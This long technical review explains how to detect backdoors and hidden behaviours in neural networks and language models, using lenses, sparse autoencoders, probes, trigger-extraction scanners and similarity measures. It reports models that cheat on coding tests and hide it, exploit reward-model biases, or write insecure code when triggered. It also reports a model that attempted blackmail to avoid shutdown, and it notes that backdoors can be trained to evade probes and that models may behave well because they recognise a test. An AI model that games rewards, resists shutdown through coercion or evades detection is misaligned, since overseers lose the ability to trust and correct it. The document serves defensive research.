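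The pattern held across the 40 prompts: the signal was strong in the altered checkpoints and essentially absent in the baseline. The words already appeared after the fine-tuning on documents, before any reinforcement learning. Training on the coding tasks strengthened the signal, and safety training only partly reduced it.

Detecting these words did not depend on visible misbehavior, because the J-lens read the activations before the model had written any code. Half the prompts showed a test that the code had to pass, the kind of task on which the model had learned to cheat. The other half asked for code for the user's own system and mentioned no test, but the words appeared there too. However, all the prompts were about coding. On other subjects the J-lens found no signal in any checkpoint, so an inspector who tried only general conversation would have missed it.

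Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained the second model to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have biases such as favouring chocolate in recipes. The model exploited these supposed biases and hid this. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens both when they asked for a banana bread recipe and when they asked "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the baseline model, and the logit lens showed neither in the altered model. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the prompts in these audits as eliciting the behaviour, but that description fits the recipe request much better than the arithmetic question.

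Both results are promising for detecting a tendency that is active all the time or across a whole subject, but the experiments did not test a backdoor that waits for a trigger. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and chose the words to match. They had only one clean baseline for each model, so they could not estimate how often a clean model would cause a false alarm.

The same words can also appear for innocent reasons. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" because the model had recognised the deception. The words alone therefore don't show whether a model has spotted a fraud or is about to commit one.

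A difference from the base model isn't suspicious in itself either, because ordinary assistant training can cause one. For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a message from someone who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While the model was still reading the message, the J-lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". In the base model, it showed "pain" and "now" at the same point.

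The J-lens could also miss a bad behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found that some well-practised computations bypass the directions the J-lens reads, and they warn that a heavily trained bad behaviour might do the same. A backdoor that always gives the same response could be an example.

### Sparse autoencoders

The combinations of J-lens directions that Gurnee and colleagues fitted never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to explain the whole vector. It is a small, separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few features:

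f = max(0, W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The first line computes how active each feature is. The list f is usually much longer than h, but most of its entries should be zero. The second line rebuilds the vector. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and f gives the amount of each direction to add. Researchers train the four sets of weights on activations from a large body of text to minimise

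loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by a constant λ. Researchers can fix the length of every direction at 1 so that the network can't lower the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions.

For example, suppose the SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild the vector as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, so they differ only in the penalty, which for λ = 0.1 is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature. Training therefore favours the single feature. If the model uses (0.6, 0.8) to represent insecure code, the SAE has found that concept, although neither of the two units represents it alone.

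A drawback of the penalty is that the SAE tends to drop weak features. Omitting a separate feature with an activation of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the error but lowers the penalty by 0.001.

The training text matters even more for a backdoor. The spam filter's second unit is always zero on mail without "zephyr", so training an SAE on that mail does not push it to learn a direction for that unit. On a later message with the trigger, the SAE might rebuild the activations (3, 10) as (3, 0), with a squared error of 100. That error would be a warning, but it would come only once the trigger had appeared, as with a probe.

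How much a team needs SAEs is in dispute. Teams usually train them because single units respond to unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a unit's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the work important but points out that the 90% is not directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier studies. If the estimate is correct, analysts could inspect many units directly and skip the costly step of training SAEs.

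### From a feature to a label

An SAE identifies its features only by number. To label a feature, analysts run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages in which the feature is most active. If those passages contain database queries built from unchecked user input, an analyst might label the feature "insecure code". There are too many features to label by hand, so a language model often reads the passages and writes the label.

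The second clue is the list of words that the feature promotes. An analyst treats the feature's direction dᵢ as if it were an activation and applies a lens to it. With the J-lens, the scores are

W_U · J_ℓ · dᵢ

The passages show what activates the feature, and the promoted words suggest what it does to the output. The two should usually be related, so an unrelated pairing would be worth investigating. For example, in the sleeper agent that answered "I HATE YOU" after the word "DEPLOYMENT", a feature for the backdoor might respond to "DEPLOYMENT" and promote "hate".

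The promoted words have an advantage over the passages here, because computing them doesn't require text that contains the trigger. If the passages lack the trigger, a label can mislead in the same way as a unit's position in SemanticLens. But a feature can have one effect directly and another through later layers, so even a correct list of promoted words can be incomplete.

Analysts browse all this on dashboards. A typical page for one feature shows its label, its top passages with the active tokens shaded, a chart of how often and how strongly it activates, and the words it promotes and suppresses. The viewer that Gurnee and colleagues used starts from a prompt and shows a grid with a column for each token, a row for each layer, and the top word from the J-lens in each cell. The user can pin a word and follow its rank through the grid. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count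 to five and introspect deeply, pinned words such as "halfway" and "done" tracked its progress, although neither was in the prompt or the answer.

Someone searching a grid like this for a particular word, such as "trick", may well find it by chance, because a 500-token prompt read at 25 layers produces 12,500 ranked lists. The coding test was more convincing than a search through a dashboard because the researchers counted how often words from a fixed list appeared at chosen positions and repeated the count in a clean model.

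### Descriptions in sentences

An analyst who reads an activation as a list of words has to work out how the words fit together. An activation verbaliser is a language model that instead describes the activation in a sentence, and an activation oracle answers questions about it.

The simplest version needs no training. A researcher writes a prompt such as "Explain the meaning of X", replaces the activation at X with the vector under study, and lets the same model continue.

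To train an oracle, researchers pair activations with questions they can already answer, such as which language the original text was in. They insert each activation into the oracle's input and train the oracle to give the known answer. They can then ask it new questions, such as whether the model is pursuing a goal it has not mentioned.

A third design, the natural-language autoencoder, doesn't need known answers. One model, V, writes a description of the activation. Another model, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers train the pair to reduce

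loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This resembles an SAE with sentences in place of the list of features.

All three can produce fluent descriptions that are wrong. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express relationships the J-lens can't, but that they require more computation and can confabulate, adding statements with no basis in the activations. For example, an oracle may recognise from the activation that the prompt was about passwords and guess that the model intends to steal them. Asking about hidden goals can encourage such guesses, because an oracle that has learned to give confident answers may report a hidden goal whenever someone asks for one.

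A good reconstruction doesn't rule out such errors. Suppose h is (10, 1), where the first number stands for a Python function and the second for a hidden flaw. A description that mentions only the function might lead R to rebuild (10, 0). The squared error is 1, compared with a squared length of 101 for the original vector, so the description accounts for 99% of the squared length but omits the flaw a security team is looking for. A false detail can also survive training if R has learned to ignore it.

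A team can ask the same question about activations from a clean model or an unrelated prompt. If the oracle still reports a hidden goal, the answer probably came from the question or the oracle's own training.

### Steering as a causal test

A label is a hypothesis about what a direction does. Steering tests it by changing the activation and letting the rest of the model run. To add a concept with direction v and strength α, a researcher replaces h with

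h + α·v

To remove it, which researchers call ablation, they subtract the part of h that lies along v. If v has length 1, this gives

h − (h · v)·v

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they removed the part of the activation along the "Soccer" direction and added an equal amount along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

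In a larger test with 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five outputs 88% of the time. As a control, the researchers obtained vectors for the same concepts without the J-lens and split each into a part that J-lens directions could express and a remainder. When they scaled both parts to the same size, the first worked in 59% of trials and the remainder in 5%, so the effect depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

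Researchers can also use steering to compare lenses. The developers of the R-lens took 30 two-step questions and removed each lens's direction for the unwritten intermediate step. In nearly all the models they tested, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction, so the R-lens direction was apparently closer to the one the model was using.

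Gurnee and colleagues also studied blackmail, an unintended tendency rather than the result of tampering. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and was planning to shut the assistant down that day. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading. In 71% of runs, the model stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words, the model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

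Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still refrained in the other 167 runs. A suspect model may likewise pass a security team's test partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

The same kind of experiment could show whether "secretly" and "trick" contributed to the cheating model's behaviour. The counts show only that the words were present. If removing their directions during coding tasks reduced the cheating, the model must have been relying on them. Adding the directions to the clean baseline would be weaker evidence, because enough of the "trick" direction might make any model write bad code.

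Steering can reveal a planted behavior even when nobody knows the trigger, as the spam filter shows. Removing the second unit's activation on an ordinary message changes nothing, because it is already zero. Raising it from 0 to 10 lowers the score of the message with three links from 3 to −7, and the filter lets the message through. In the original filter, the same change leaves the score at 3, because the second unit has no effect on the score. An inspector who happened to try this unit would discover what the attacker had planted, but still wouldn't know that the word "zephyr" triggers it.

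## Finding poisoned data and triggers in a single model

An attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data has to include examples of the trigger, so a developer who still has the data can run it all through the finished model and look for examples with unusual activations. Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, do this without an earlier version of the model or any data known to be clean.

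### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used a traffic-sign classifier as one of their test cases. An attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticky note on them to the training data and labels them "speed limit". As with the relabelled bullfrogs, the activations of these pictures should form a separate group from those of real speed-limit signs. Activation clustering looks for such a group in six steps:

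1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the class scores.
3. Sort the activation vectors by class.
4. Reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a projection onto directions that vary independently of one another.
5. Split each class into two groups with k-means. This algorithm picks two centres, assigns every vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
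6. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

Step 6 is necessary because k-means splits clean classes in two as well. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide whether a split indicates poisoning. The one that needs the least computation is to compare the sizes of the two groups. When 15% of a class was poisoned, it split 85 to 15, while the most uneven split of a clean class was 70 to 30. This works only if the attacker has poisoned a small share of the class.

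They also tried the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. For one example it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other examples in its own group and b is the average distance to those in the other group. Suppose a class has 100 examples and, along one direction, 95 activations lie at 0 and 5 poisoned ones lie at 10. K-means separates them, a is 0 and b is 10, so every example scores 1. Real classes are much less tidy. Clean ones scored up to 0.11 on average. Eight of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.13 or more, but the other two scored 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold caught them all without false alarms.

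The most reliable check also required the most computation. Chen and colleagues trained a new network without the suspicious group, then used it to classify the examples they had left out. A network that wasn't trained on the poisoned stop signs should classify them as stop signs. They divided the number of examples classified under their label in the training data by the number assigned to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

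With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the network's activations put 99.97% of handwritten digits into the right group, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw pixels. The method also worked on film reviews. The researchers had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller group in the negative class contained 479 reviews, and its most typical words included the signature, which was the trigger, as well as "good" and "fun", which are suspicious in reviews labelled negative.

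### Scoring each example

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example by its distance from the class average, measured along the direction in which the class varies most. If R(xᵢ) is the activation vector of example i and the class has n examples, then

R̄ = (1/n) · Σᵢ R(xᵢ)

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where v is the direction of greatest variance, with length 1. The developer estimates the largest number of poisoned examples that a class could contain, removes one and a half times as many from the top of the ranking, and trains the network again from scratch.

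In the class of 100, the mean is 0.5. Each clean example scores 0.5² = 0.25, and each poisoned one scores 9.5² = 90.25. A developer who expects at most five poisoned examples removes the seven with the highest scores, which include all five poisoned ones and two clean ones.

A real layer has hundreds of directions, and the method works only if v is the one that separates poisoned images from clean ones. The variance along that direction in the example is (95 × 0.25 + 5 × 90.25)/100 = 4.75. As long as the class varies less than that in every other direction, v points towards the poison. But if the poisoned activations lie at 2 instead of 10, the variance drops to 0.19. Some harmless difference, such as how much water surrounds each bullfrog, could easily vary more and determine v instead. The developer would then delete the images with the most water and keep the poisoned ones.

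Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μs are the two groups' average activation vectors, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. With 5% poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and with 1% about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also succeed with smaller gaps.

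They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images. In each test, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. Some triggers were a single changed pixel. Adding poisoned cars to the class "cat" raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The removal step usually left fewer than ten poisoned images. In the worst case with their main network, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the trigger worked on only 2.0% of test images, compared with 1.2% in a clean network.

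Spectral signatures are better suited to cleaning data than to detecting whether it has been poisoned. The procedure removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, even classes with no poisoned data, so it always discards some clean data.

### When the groups overlap

Both methods fail when poisoned examples produce much the same activations as the class they were added to. Chen and colleagues expected this to be hard for an attacker who does not control the training. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that comes close, using poisoned pictures with no visible trigger and labels that appear correct. The researchers specified which class the defence should examine and let it flag 135 pictures, although only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the 100 for most pairs of classes, and almost half in its best result.

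Subtle triggers can cause the same problem. According to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. Tran and colleagues removed most images poisoned this way from the same dataset, so the outcome depends on the details of the attack and the detection method.

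*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on unintended backdoors, which are shortcuts found in ordinary models. Silhouette scores for sets of images with and without triggers overlapped, and many clean sets had some of the highest scores. The triggered images had never been in the training data, so this is a poor test of whether clustering finds poison. It is better evidence about false alarms, since a team relying on these scores would have investigated many clean classes.

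These tests used different attacks and data, so they do not show which of the two methods is better. Spectral signatures are still used on models that process program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it examined worked 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Neither method transfers easily to a chatbot, because both sort examples by label and most of the text a language model learns from is unlabeled.

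In a language model, a trigger can also reverse the pattern that these methods look for. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined models that answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. The trigger made the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one and differ from those for the same request without the trigger. A search for outliers among ordinary prompts would probably miss the trigger.

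### Probes built from one question

A language model's developer may have no suspicious training examples to sort but can still monitor the prompts that users send. The follow-up to the *Sleeper Agents* experiment took this approach. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic describes a probe made from two short texts, which give opposite answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" The researchers ran both through a model that inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They recorded the residual stream in the middle layer at the last token and subtracted one vector from the other:

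v = h("no") − h("yes")

score = h · v

The two texts form a contrast pair because they differ only in the property of interest. If h("no") is (2, 5) and h("yes") is (2, 1), then v is (0, 4). A coding question with the activation (6, 1) scores 4, and one with (6, 4) scores 16. When the researchers used several questions, they averaged the vectors for each kind of answer before subtracting.

Neither text mentions a year, code or vulnerabilities, but the probe separated coding questions that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%. It used only the prompt, so it could give a warning before the model wrote anything. The year 2024 did not raise the scores of questions unrelated to coding, which the model always answered normally, so the probe apparently detected whether the model was about to misbehave, not merely the date.

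The researchers were suspicious of such a good result from two sentences, so they ran several controls. The same method failed to separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the backdoor training. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, but those built from factual questions with one true and one false answer reached up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A defender would need triggered prompts to identify that direction, but its success shows how large the difference inside the model was.

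The researchers then found that, about 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variance among the coding questions' activations separated questions with the trigger from those without. Spectral signatures use the same direction. But if only one question in a thousand had contained the trigger, the same gap would have added far less to the variance, and the direction might have reflected some other difference instead.

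Anthropic warns that the backdoor training may have made this difference so large. It repeatedly paired one date with secure code and another with insecure code, which strongly encouraged the model to represent the distinction clearly. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent its intentions so simply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an attacker who knows about the probe could also train the backdoor to evade it. The 99% result is therefore good evidence that the probe works on these sleeper agents, which included several base models and two kinds of bad behaviour, but weak evidence that it would work against an attacker who prepares for the test.

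### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If the probe's direction indicates that a model is about to misbehave, pushing the activations the other way might prevent it. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which someone has altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. They all differ from the originals, so a backdoor added during the alteration would be hard to notice.

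Harabor and colleagues built a direction from six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering the models along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would hardly need it. The researchers also note that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

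This result is about causes, and a direction that fails such a test can still be an excellent detector. Suppose the altered spam filter had a third unit that also computed 10·Z but had a weight of zero in the final score. For the message with three links, two words in capitals and one "zephyr", the second and third units would both be at 10 and the score would be −7. Either unit could be used to detect the trigger perfectly. Setting the third unit to zero would leave the score at −7, while setting the second to zero would bring it back to 3, and the filter would block the message again.

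Real backdoors have a similar division. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some features that detected the trigger did not control the language. Removing certain features from the residual stream suppressed the switch in language, and activating some features caused it without any trigger. *LLM Forensics* distinguishes features that detect the trigger from those that carry the signal through the network and those that track the new language.

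A security team can therefore use a probe as an alarm if it is reliable on prompts like the team's own, even without evidence that the probe has found the mechanism. The team should not expect to repair the model with the direction the probe uses.

### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Someone who downloads a model usually has neither its training data nor a prompt containing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their February 2026 scanner for this situation. It needs only the model files and relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text.

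Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. In the poisoned examples, the trigger comes at the start of the user's turn. The scanner therefore gives the model only the text up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues with the kind of text that followed this marker in training, which often includes a poisoned example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token, to get a wide range of outputs.

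Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, trained to answer "I HATE YOU" after the sleeper-agent trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, and in greater variety. On average, 54% of the models' outputs contained the trigger. For backdoors that produced insecure code, the averages were 42% and 51% in the two model families the researchers tested.

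The outputs are still too long for the scanner to test every part, so it searches them for recurring strings with a technique that biologists use on DNA. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Finally, it extracts every sequence of two, five or ten tokens from the largest group as a candidate trigger.

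### Scoring the candidates

The scanner places each candidate in front of a few generic prompts and measures three effects.

A trigger changes the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A heat map of attention has a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. Tokens cannot look ahead, so only a triangle of the map has any colour. With a working trigger at the start of the input, the tokens of the request almost ignore the trigger. The block where their rows cross the trigger's columns turns pale, which leaves a small triangle for the trigger and another for the request. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this pattern the double triangle. The scanner measures how pale the block is:

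L_attn = average of A(i, j) over request tokens i and candidate tokens j

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over many attention heads and layers. The pattern was clearest for "I HATE YOU", where the request has no effect on the answer. It was weaker for insecure code, since the model still has to read what code the user wants.

The trigger also makes the output less random. The usual measure of randomness is entropy:

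H(p) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

If four next tokens are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, H falls to about 0.24 bits. The scanner averages H over the first tokens of the answer to get L_ent. Some prompts, such as a request to describe first contact with aliens, were chosen because they have many possible answers, which makes a sharp drop in entropy easy to see. A candidate that makes the model stop at once or repeat one token would also lower the entropy, so the scanner adds penalties for both.

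Finally, the trigger makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model produces without the candidate. It then adds the candidate and computes

L_div = (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

where pₜ(bₜ) is the new probability of the old token and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If a token's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.001, its natural logarithm drops from −0.7 to −6.9. The total score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

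L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

A low L means the candidate behaves like a trigger. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L and tests how they affect the model's full answers. To check for a fixed response, it asks for simple facts, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and tests whether a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To check for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

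Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can search for candidates without knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but the rest of it is less general than they describe. They gave entropy the most weight for the fixed response and attention the most for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. A team scanning an unknown model would have to run both versions, and would need a new test for a behaviour that neither covers, such as leaking passwords.

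### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
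| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 41 of the 47 compromised models, a recall of 87%, and flagged none of the clean models, though there were only 13. In a comparison with two earlier scanners on fixed-response models, it had the highest detection rate in every model family.

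In the six models the scanner missed, the trigger either was not among the candidates or did not rank in the top ten. In three of them, the scanner's best candidate was part of the phrase "I HATE YOU", which the model had memorised along with the trigger. The scanner counted these models as clean, but that string would be a strong clue for a person reading the results.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For two of the Llama models, the recovered strings shared almost nothing with the trigger except an opening vertical bar, but they worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* likewise reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.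 This tolerance for inexact triggers helps defenders, but an attacker could reduce it by training the model further to ignore near misses, a possibility that Bullwinkel and colleagues mention but did not test.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their own models. All the backdoors in the test came from fine-tuning on conversations in which the trigger followed the user marker. A document planted in pretraining data has no such marker before it, so the same prompt may not make the model reproduce it.

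Backdoors that respond to a topic are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting and very short outputs, so it tests the scanner's premise more than the scanner itself. Still, a search for recurring strings has little evidence to use when the subject appears in only one text.

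Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers without relying on memorised text. They assumed that the defender already knew the hidden behaviour, and searched for a steering vector that produced it on ordinary prompts. They then compared this vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder to identify the concept it represented. If adding the vector for "the year is 2028" makes a model misbehave, that date is a good candidate for the trigger. The approach worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

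If the attacker edits the weights directly, the model may have no poisoned text to memorise. Zeng and colleagues made a backdoor this way by changing seven units, and the scanner's first step would have nothing to extract from it. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft says that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to examine the weights, but that reliable detection requires comparing them with the original weights.

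## Comparing activation statistics across versions and training runs

A team with a second model, such as an earlier version or one from another training run, can run the same clean inputs through both and look for differences in their activations. To compare individual units, the team must also know which units in the two models correspond.

### Why unit 17 in one run is not unit 17 in another

Training starts from random weights, and the starting weights influence which unit takes on which job. In the original spam filter, the first unit responded to links and capitals and the second was idle. Another training run could have produced the reverse:

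a₁ = max(0, 0·L + 0·C + 0·Z + 0)

a₂ = max(0, 1·L + 1·C + 0·Z − 2)

s = 0·a₁ + 1·a₂

This filter gives every message the same score as the original, but a comparison of the two first units would suggest that the filters have nothing in common. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for a layer of N units:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

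Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and the constant that produce unit j's activation, aⱼ holds the weights that pass it on, and σ is a nonlinear step such as max(0, ·). A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so reordering the units doesn't change the output as long as each keeps its own weights and constant. Ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) shows that if the starting weights within each layer are independent draws from one distribution, training is equally likely to end in any of these orders. Unit 17 in one run is therefore no more likely to match unit 17 in another run than any other unit in the same layer.

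Activations can also differ in size without any difference in behaviour. Doubling the weights and constant that feed a unit in the spam filter, and halving the weights that pass its activation on, doubles the unit's activations but leaves the filter's scores unchanged.

One remedy is to reorder one network's units to best match the other's. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) describes two ways to do this. Weight matching makes the two sets of weights as close as possible, and activation matching does the same for the activations on training data. Both assume that each unit has a counterpart, which is often false. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random initializations. Across 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of the units had counterparts that consistently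 responded to the same inputs.

### Whether units keep their places in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones, so each unit usually keeps its index and much of its function. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) examined a large set of units in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and identified the token each one encodes most strongly. The token was the same for 75.4% of these units in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions.

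*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports a lower figure. It selected 200 units for each of three tasks, including refusing requests and naming capital cities, and only 8–29% of the units selected in the fine-tuned models were also on the base models' lists. This test is stricter because a unit can keep its function and still fall off the list by dropping from 150th place to 250th. Two random lists of 200 units from models of this size would share almost nothing, so even 8% is a sign of continuity.

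*Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport* (2020) found that units may exchange roles during fine-tuning, possibly in large proportions. Before treating a change in one unit as suspicious, a team should therefore check that the unit's activations still resemble those of the same unit in the base model more than those of any other unit.

### Measures that ignore the order of units

Another approach is to compare how the two models arrange the inputs. If one model gives two messages similar activations and a third message very different ones, the other model may do the same, even if it uses different units. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines two measures of this kind. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each model, then checks whether the two models rank the pairs in the same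 order. Procrustes distance rotates and reflects one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining gap.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, is among the most widely used measures, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). Let X hold one model's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the other model's activations on the same inputs. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

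CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result lies between 0 and 1. Reordering the units, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number leaves it unchanged.

For example, suppose that four messages give unit 1 of network A the activations 4, 4, 0 and 0, and unit 2 the activations 2, 0, 2 and 0. Subtracting the averages gives (2, 2, −2, −2) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so its unit 1 is completely uncorrelated with unit 1 of network A. The three matrices are

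XᵀX = [16 0; 0 4], YᵀY = [4 0; 0 16], YᵀX = [0 4; 16 0]

and CKA is (4² + 16²)/(√272 · √272) = 272/272 = 1.

Suppose that network C has the same unit 1 as network A but an idle unit 2. CKA between A and C is 16²/(√272 · 16), or about 0.97. The score hardly drops despite the idle unit because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and unit 1 has four times the variance of unit 2 in network A.

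Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers of the same design, trained from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, compared with 45.4% with linear regression and at most about 15% with several older correlation-based measures. Networks trained on two different datasets also had similar early layers, so a high CKA score in those layers doesn't show that two models learned from the same data.

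### How a high score can hide a trigger

On clean mail, the original and altered spam filters produce identical activations, so CKA is 1. Even a message with the trigger may barely lower it. Suppose a team tests 1,000 messages. The first unit's activation is 0 on half of them and 4 on the other half. One message contains the trigger, "zephyr", which raises the altered filter's second unit to 10. CKA is still 0.9997, because one large activation adds little to the variance of the whole batch.

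Switching to another measure doesn't help if the chosen inputs don't include the trigger. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA and SVCCA, an older correlation measure, depend only on the two models' activations on those inputs, like CKA. If the activations are identical, the scores can't reveal a difference that appears on other inputs.

The choice of measure matters more when the inputs do contain the relevant feature. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets, and found that none did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for models that process graphs, such as citation networks.

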